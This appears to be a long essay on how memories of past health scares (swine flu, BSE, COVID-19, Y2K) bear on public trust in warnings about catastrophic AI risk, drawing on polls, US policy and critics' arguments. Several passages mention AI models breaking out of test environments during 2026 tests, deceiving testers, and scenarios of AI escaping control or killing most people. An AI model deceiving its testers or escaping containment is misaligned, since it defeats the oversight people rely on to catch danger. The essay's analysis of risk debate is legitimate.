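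In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans ranked technology companies fourth among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies. The institute had published the pause letter, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Still, the ranking suggests that the public has not given up on scientists, though it may not see the companies' own researchers as independent.

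### What happens when people read a warning

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect readers. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about its benefits.

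In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants who read catastrophic headlines about AI became more afraid of such scenarios but no less concerned about present harms, which worried people more than the catastrophic scenarios did. Calo had argued that money and attention are limited, so emphasis on extinction would come at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in participants' concerns, but their experiments could not test the effect on budgets or legislative time.

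The headlines raised fear a few years after a pandemic that many participants thought the authorities had mishandled, which suggests that past health scares have not left people generally immune to warnings of disaster. But reading a headline is a mild test, and people may become more fearful for a few minutes without taking the danger more seriously a month later. An average can also hide a minority who responded with scorn.

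### How Washington responded

By September 2026 some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump objected because he thought China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. His objection concerned the consequences of acting on a warning, so an official who believed everything Coxon wrote could also make it.

The administration responded mainly through agreements with the companies. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

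An executive order issued on the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that the order did not change the legal definition. Until then the phrase had mostly meant a hypothetical machine that might escape human control. In SARF's terms the order changed the phrase's symbolic connotation, but nobody knows whether using it for tools such as spreadsheet assistants will make the danger sound ordinary or make the tools sound alarming.

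Members of Congress proposed stronger measures. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a full testing regime, according to Common Dreams. The three main bills would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

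| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the bills had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Congress was moving more slowly than the public seemed to want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Public First's respondents were more divided over the president's reason for caution, that the United States might fall behind other countries. Forty-three percent would accept falling behind to make AI safer,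 while 37 percent would accept the safety risk to stay ahead.

Voters who rank AI below most other issues put little pressure on legislators, whatever they tell pollsters about extinction. That could explain the delay even if memories of unused vaccine and destroyed cattle played no part. Officials may privately remember those episodes, as Boris Johnson said he had remembered BSE, but the reasons they gave in public were about China.

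### Do memories of past scares predict doubt?

The polls allow only an indirect test of whether past health scares cause doubt about AI risk. Republicans' confidence in scientists had fallen sharply by the end of 2021. If that loss of confidence made people dismiss warnings about AI, conservatives should have been less worried about AI than liberals by 2023.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45 percent of conservatives and 42 percent of liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

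This timing counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Distrust may still have kept people from responding to new warnings while leaving their existing fears unchanged, so that Hinton, Hubinger and others persuaded liberals but not conservatives. Alternatively, conservatives may have been following a president who opposed slowing AI down, since people often adopt the views of a leader they support. The YouGov percentages fit both explanations.

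Opinion about the pace of AI may have divided by party in a similar way. In YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Some of that change may come from differences in pollster and question wording.

Other evidence suggests that broad social categories explain little of the variation in concern about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, found that demographic characteristics accounted for only 8 percent of it among Americans, and that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Personal memories could explain some of the rest, but so could personality, news habits and random variation in survey answers. In Britain, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended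 to see more benefit in various uses of AI, but its questions were about particular applications, not catastrophe.

A direct test would have to link the two attitudes in the same people. The 2023 survey that asked Americans about both vaccine requirements and AI turning against humanity comes close, but its figures by party cannot show whether the people who resented the requirements also dismissed the danger from AI. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because someone who distrusts all authorities may reject both a vaccine mandate and an AI warning without either attitude having caused the other.

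The fracking researchers found a better method when they prompted people to think about fracking before asking about geothermal energy. Researchers could study health scares the same way, by randomly assigning people to be reminded of the 1976 swine flu vaccine, of the minister who said British beef was safe, or of neither, and then showing everyone the same warning about AI. If false alarms cause doubt, people reminded of the vaccine should believe the warning less than people given no reminder. If false reassurance makes people vigilant, those reminded of the minister should believe it more. The researchers would need to ask separately how likely people thought a catastrophe was, how much priority it deserved and whether they trusted the person warning them, because a reminder might change one of these answers but not the others.

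## Past scares as an argument about AI risk

Polls have not shown whether memories of past scares make people doubt warnings about AI. But many writers who reject the warnings cite earlier scares as their reason. Whether the scares are a good reason for doubt is a separate question from whether they caused it. Some writers point to a long history of failed prophecies, while others think COVID-19 alone is enough of a precedent.

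### Disasters that never came

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted a pandemic that would kill tens of millions in a short time, but COVID-19 killed seven million in three years.

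The political scientist John Mueller has collected prophecies about war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he recalls that a British prime minister predicted after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War later ended almost without violence.

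These lists support a better argument than "they were wrong before". The forecasters were often eminent and sincere, so those qualities are not enough to make a new forecast credible. They also tended to project a danger forward as if nobody would adapt to it, but farmers grew more food and governments negotiated. If clever people predict doom whether or not it is near, another such prediction is only weak evidence that it is.

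Several of the examples are weaker than they look. If the estimates of COVID-19's excess deaths and of the deaths vaccines prevented are about right, the pandemic would have killed nearly 30 million people without vaccines, as the pundit predicted. The war the prime minister feared also came and killed tens of millions of Europeans.

Lewis also leaves nuclear war off his list of imaginary catastrophes because he thinks it posed a real threat to humanity, although it has never happened. He therefore accepts that a danger can be real even if the disaster never comes, but the rest of his list depends on ignoring that possibility.

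Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is a reason to hope people will prevent an AI catastrophe, but they are unlikely to decide to restrain AI unless somebody persuades them that the danger is real.

### COVID-19 as the precedent

About a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the conservative site HotAir published David Strom's column *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026). Strom suspected that somebody had planned the alarm to justify regulation, though he conceded there was no direct proof. He quoted an X user who wrote that, after COVID-19, it might be hard to persuade people to let a worldwide elite control the most powerful technology.

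The British opinion site UnHerd used the same precedent in the headline of Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). Lind argues that AI is not a single thing but a set of tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine, defence and commerce, so existing laws, with some changes, should be enough. He points out that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the fight against monopolies under President Biden, had both just said something similar. The argument works well for hiring software or medical devices, but less well for a general-purpose model. Courts also usually act after the harm is done, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

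The best argument from COVID-19 is about how governments behave. *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, published by the Brownstone Institute, a group that opposed lockdowns, says that governments lose the feedback that corrects mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe. In its account, they can describe failures as necessities, make other people bear the harm, and keep information secret on security grounds. They can then use a hypothetical future harm to justify almost any policy.

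The history of health scares gives this argument some support. President Ford's personal backing made the 1976 vaccination programme hard to stop, and many American school districts kept teaching online long after much of Europe had reopened its schools. But false reassurance also suppresses feedback, as when British officials restricted information about BSE to protect exports. The argument is a good reason to demand review dates, published evidence and independent checks in any law on AI. It has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, so someone could accept all of it and still think the risk was 10 percent. The comparison also leaves out how many people the rules would affect. Lockdowns restricted nearly everyone, whereas most proposals about catastrophic AI risk would restrict a small number of companies.

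Some comparisons are only about tone. A writer for The Cannon Online complained that a viral 2026 essay on AI by Matt Shumer resembled the viral essays of early 2020, which said that something big was coming and life would never be the same. Those essays were right that something big was coming, since Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans.

### Who gains from the alarm

The previous debate over Coxon and his colleagues raised the suspicion that AI companies use talk of extinction as advertising. Kayser-Bril (2026) develops this suspicion in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* by contrasting AI with other industries. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Nuclear companies always played down the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril argues that AI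 executives instead talk about terrible future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control the technology. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause actually paused.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call the alarm about AI an inverted moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, the press exaggerates a minor incident, respectable people condemn some group as a threat to society, and officials introduce controls that often outlast the panic. With AI, the alarm comes from the people selling the product. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry warns that it will kill us all. Strom thinks the companies want regulation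 that smaller rivals cannot afford.

Calling fear of a future danger a "moral panic" assumes that the fear is exaggerated, which still has to be shown. The term applies when outrage far exceeds the actual harm, and nobody can make that comparison without first estimating how large the danger is.

There is also little evidence that the supposed strategy works. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused it. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also note that many people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction do not share the executives' financial interests. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the question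 too.

If the suspicion is correct, and a company would warn of extinction whether or not its product was dangerous, then its warning carries no information, and listeners should believe whatever they would have believed without it. To conclude that the product is safe, they would need evidence about the product or the views of people with nothing to gain. Sumner (2026) makes a similar point in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, allowing that AI leaders may be liars and that their products could still cause a worldwide disaster. Even Strom partly agrees. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), published the same day as his first column, he accepts that AI has real dangers, though he worries more about control of information than about killer machines.

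People who offer reassurance can also have financial interests. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, told a *New York Times* conference that fears about AI were typical, because everything from trains to electricity had once seemed like the end of the world. Venture capitalists generally do better when regulators leave new technologies alone, but that doesn't prove Guo wrong, just as the companies' profits don't prove Coxon wrong.

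### The lesson of 2009

People who take warnings of disaster seriously have their own favourite precedent, the early dismissal of COVID-19. Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026), an article about pandemics and precaution, recalls that Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of Ontario, called WHO the "World Hysteria Organization" over its response to swine flu in 2009. On 3 March 2020 the American radio host Dennis Prager made the same joke about its response to COVID-19, pointing out that SARS had killed only 774 people and that six Americans had died of the new disease.

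Prager judged the new virus by WHO's reputation, although better evidence was available from China and Italy. The episode is a good reason not to treat a record of false alarms as evidence about a particular virus. It does not follow that the next alarm is likely to be true, since someone who dismissed the 1976 swine flu warnings would have been right. Mindplex also suggests that scepticism left over from 2009 helped stop Britain from acting on the Cygnus exercise, but cites no document connecting the two.

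Another reply is that justified warnings mostly come to nothing, as with tornadoes and icy roads. But the people who give a warning and those who must act on it may have different interests. Suppose a shepherd would lose 100 units to a wolf and each neighbour would lose only 10, while each neighbour who runs up the hill to help loses 1. The shepherd wants them to come whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent, but coming is worthwhile for them only above 10 percent. If he calls them at 5 percent, they may reasonably stay home.

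Human extinction would harm everyone, but preventing it would burden some people more than others. A patient who hopes AI will find a cure may accept more risk than a healthy person would to get it sooner.

In a modern version of the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy warns on three separate days that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. By the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats the village. The moral is sound, but the wolf arrives unusually early, since the chance of at least one wolf in three such alarms is only 14 percent. If the boy's figure were correct, 60 alarms in a row without a wolf would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so after such a run the villagers would have good reason to think he was exaggerating.

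### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

Some critics say that people who warn about AI have already lost their credibility, because companies keep releasing new models and the world has not ended. This criticism is fair only if somebody predicted that those models would end the world. Neither the 2023 letter calling for a pause nor the statement on extinction contained that prediction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

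OpenAI's worries about releasing GPT-2 now seem excessive. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations. It thought such models might threaten human existence if they were badly misaligned. Companies have since released many of them without a catastrophe. Advocates can ask for safeguards without predicting that disaster will follow if they are absent. But if advocates repeatedly ask for safeguards on systems that turn out to be harmless, the public may reasonably conclude that they set their thresholds too low.

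The next supposed false alarm may be "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in the middle of 2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker criticised the scenario in November 2026 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that the group had considered 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But the group had given 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches human abilities, not for extinction, and its median dates were later. People who know only the title may remember the scenario as a failed prediction that the world would end in 2027, much as people remember Alar as a proven false alarm.

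Pinker also reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Mueller objects to such figures, saying that someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years can claim to have been "90 percent right" if nothing happens.

Forecasters can prevent this with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If nothing happens, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01, one of 1 percent scores 0.0001, and one of certainty that the event would happen scores 1. The person who said 10 percent therefore does slightly worse than the sceptic who said 1 percent, and can't claim to have been 90 percent right. Mueller is correct that one such forecast is nearly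 impossible to check, because the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 is tiny. Forecasters can earn or lose trust much faster by making many predictions about the next year or two, such as which tasks AI will be able to do. "AI 2027" has plenty of these, so readers can score it without waiting for 2030.

Sceptics have made predictions too. *No sacred cows*, in The Spectator Australia, cites people in the industry who think that systems based on language models will never be more than very good at particular tasks, but general-purpose models have already made that look doubtful. The columnist also suggests that AI alarm appeared just as interest in climate alarm was collapsing, but Bostrom and Hawking were already giving prominent warnings about AI in 2014.

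### The Y2K bug

Both sides of the debate over AI risk cite the Y2K bug as an example. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent billions of dollars on repairs, and some governments printed extra banknotes in case people rushed to withdraw their savings. Very little went wrong when the date changed.

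Sceptics treat the Y2K bug as a panic over nothing, while defenders of the repair effort say that little went wrong because programmers had worked on the problem for more than a decade. An international centre tracked each country's progress, and Russia and the United States cooperated to stop faulty computers from giving a false warning of a missile attack. The defenders are describing the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger look exaggerated, and testing their claim requires evidence from places that did less. Italy and South Korea spent relatively little and had few serious failures, which suggests that many organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. But countries that spent less may also have depended less on old software, and they benefited from programs that others had already repaired.

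The millennium bug could do harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairing important systems was sensible, but by late 1999 governments had tested their main systems and were confident they would work, so predictions that society would collapse were much less reasonable.

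Y2K is a poor guide to AI, whether people cite it to dismiss the risk or to stress it. Engineers knew what the fault was, when it would cause failures and how to fix it. Nobody knows when AI might become capable of causing a catastrophe, and researchers have not agreed on how to control a system much more capable than people.

### Who picks the cases

Anyone can produce a high or low rate of false alarms by choosing examples to fit. A list of failed predictions, like the one from CSIS, has a failure rate of 100 percent because it includes only failures. It also leaves out disasters that few people expected. Lewis himself blames some of today's anxiety on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, both of which caught governments unprepared. A fair count would include warnings that came true, warnings that did not, and disasters that officials missed or played down.

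Hansen and Tickner checked 88 supposed false alarms and confirmed only four, which shows how much the number of false alarms can depend on who counts them. Among the best-known health scares, only the 1976 swine flu was a clear false alarm, while BSE and COVID-19 killed people after officials had reassured the public. These well-known cases are not a fair sample, because people tend to forget scares that fizzled out quickly.

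Critics can find many failed prophecies if they look back far enough. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) begins with Wulfstan, an archbishop of York who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Vikings were overrunning the country at the time, and a Danish king ruled it two years later, so Wulfstan had reason to be pessimistic. But he was interpreting a war as a sign of the end, and nobody could examine his reasoning the way a scientist can examine a claim about a virus or a computer program.

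Guo's examples of trains and electricity have the opposite problem, because they did not involve predictions of extinction. Some Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers objected to overhead electric wires after several people died. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. Plaintiffs in a 2008 lawsuit claimed that it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists examined the claim and explained why this would not happen, and almost all of them agreed. AI specialists, however, are divided, and some of the most distinguished are warning of catastrophe.

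*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes short, intense periods of fear about humanity's future, such as the 1920s, that tend to follow rapid changes in science, technology and world politics. This pattern helps explain when people become afraid, but it doesn't show whether their fears are mistaken. Science sometimes creates new dangers, as it did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

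In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools. They reject treating AI as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. If they are right, the history of other technologies is the best guide, and it suggests accidents followed by gradual adaptation. If AI systems could pursue goals of their own and outwit people, that history would be much less useful. Choosing a comparison therefore requires evidence about what kind of thing AI is.

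### When the hazard keeps changing

A record of false alarms is most useful when the danger stays roughly the same. Tornadoes next year will be much like tornadoes this year, so forecasters can learn from past warnings. But AI companies release more capable systems every few months, so a year without disaster is good evidence about the systems people used that year and weaker evidence about their successors.

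Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe either stays at 0.1 percent or starts there and doubles every year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5 percent in the first case and 96.9 percent in the second, so five such years barely help to tell the two cases apart. The chance of a catastrophe in the following five years is 0.5 percent in the first case and 71 percent in the second.

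The Mindplex article makes the same point with a disease that doubles every ten days, which would infect only about 500 people in three months but everybody on earth in 330 days. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, and AI risk might also level off or fall if safety research keeps pace, as it did in air travel. The example shows only that danger can grow during a period without disasters, so people have to study what is changing. The break-ins of 2026 are more informative than several uneventful years because they revealed something new about what the models could and would do.

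### Why extinction warnings always look wrong

Every prediction of human extinction by a date that has now passed was wrong. If one had been right, nobody would be alive to know, so people can only ever look back on failed extinction predictions, however dangerous the past was.

If 1,000 planets each faced ten dangers, and each danger had a 10 percent chance of destroying all life there, about 349 planets would survive. Historians on each surviving planet would count ten false alarms. If the ten dangers were imaginary on another 1,000 planets, all of those planets would survive, and their historians would also count ten false alarms. A historian who knew only that the ten warnings hadn't come true could not tell which group their own planet belonged to.

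Philosophers disagree about whether the historian can learn something from being alive. Some would say yes, because 1,000 of the 1,349 surviving planets are in the safe group, so the historian has about a 74 percent chance of living on one of those. Others reply that historians could never have found themselves on a dead planet, so they can learn nothing from their survival. This dispute has limited relevance to AI, because survival is at most evidence about the ten old dangers. Humanity's survival of the Cold War may mean that nuclear war was less likely than Morgenthau thought, but it is very weak evidence about a technology that did not yet exist.

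The unbroken record of failed extinction predictions therefore neither supports nor refutes a new one. It also doesn't help someone who predicts extinction and then explains away each year that passes without it. That person needs other evidence, which smaller events can supply because people survive them. If researchers predict that a model will deceive its testers or break out of a test environment, others can check. Warnings of large disasters short of extinction can also be compared with what happened, and some of those disasters, including a second world war and a severe pandemic, did occur.

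### AI compared with the health scares

The health scares differ from the AI warnings, and from one another, in ways that a count of failures hides.

| Warning | Evidence at the time | Who gave it, and their interests | Had it happened before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | An outbreak in one army camp and no further spread | Health officials and researchers, some hoping to show the value of prevention | Yes, most severely in 1918 |
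| BSE, before 1996 | Sick cattle and a sick cat, but no known human cases | A few scientists, while a ministry that supported farmers gave reassurance | Not from cattle, though people had caught a related disease by eating human remains |
| Alar, 1989 | Tumours in mice given very large doses | An environmental group that was campaigning against pesticides | Other chemicals had caused cancer |
| Flu, 2009 | Cases in 74 countries, with an uncertain death rate | WHO, some of whose advisers had ties to drug companies | Yes, several times |
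| COVID-19, February 2020 | Many deaths in China and an estimated death rate of about 1 percent | Mostly scientists and health agencies | Yes, in SARS and in earlier pandemics |
| AI catastrophe, 2026 | Break-ins during tests, and arguments about more capable systems | Company staff with money at stake, and academics without it | No |

The evidence for an AI catastrophe is less direct than the evidence for COVID-19 was in February 2020, when doctors could already count deaths. The AI case is more like BSE in 1990, when there was a plausible way for people to be harmed and an unexpected event had weakened the usual reassurance, but nobody had yet been a victim. Scientists could at least inject BSE into animals and see what happened. AI researchers can test current models, but not future systems more capable than any they have built.

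Some of the people warning about AI risk also build the technology they warn about, which is unusual. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, critics suspected that drug companies gained from alarm because they sold the remedy. AI companies may also gain if customers or governments pay them for protection, but they could lose a great deal if the public demanded a halt. It is reasonable to be suspicious of their warnings and to look for warnings from people outside the companies.

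People more readily believe in a hazard that has happened before, as Taiwan showed in 2020 after its experience with SARS. But a precedent can also mislead. The memory of the 1918 flu made a small swine flu outbreak in 1976 seem more threatening, and the comparison with scrapie made BSE seem less so. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, so people compare it to a pandemic, Y2K or a film about killer robots, and their choice of comparison largely determines how worried they are.

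The most important difference between past health scares and catastrophic AI risk is whether people can recover from a mistake. Mindplex distinguishes harm from ruin. COVID-19 raised deaths in London from about 49,000 in a usual year to about 59,000 in 2020, and the plague of 1665 killed about a quarter of Londoners. London recovered from both, but recovery from extinction is impossible. A precaution against extinction can therefore be worthwhile at a much lower probability than one against a flu epidemic.

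This reasoning needs a limit, or any invented doomsday would justify any expense. Mindplex accepts that a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin calls for a different response from a 10 percent chance. Precautions can also do permanent harm. A company can resume training a model after an unnecessary pause, but patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found sooner. How long a pause should last depends on the benefits lost and the danger that remains, and officials can revise their estimates of both as evidence comes in.
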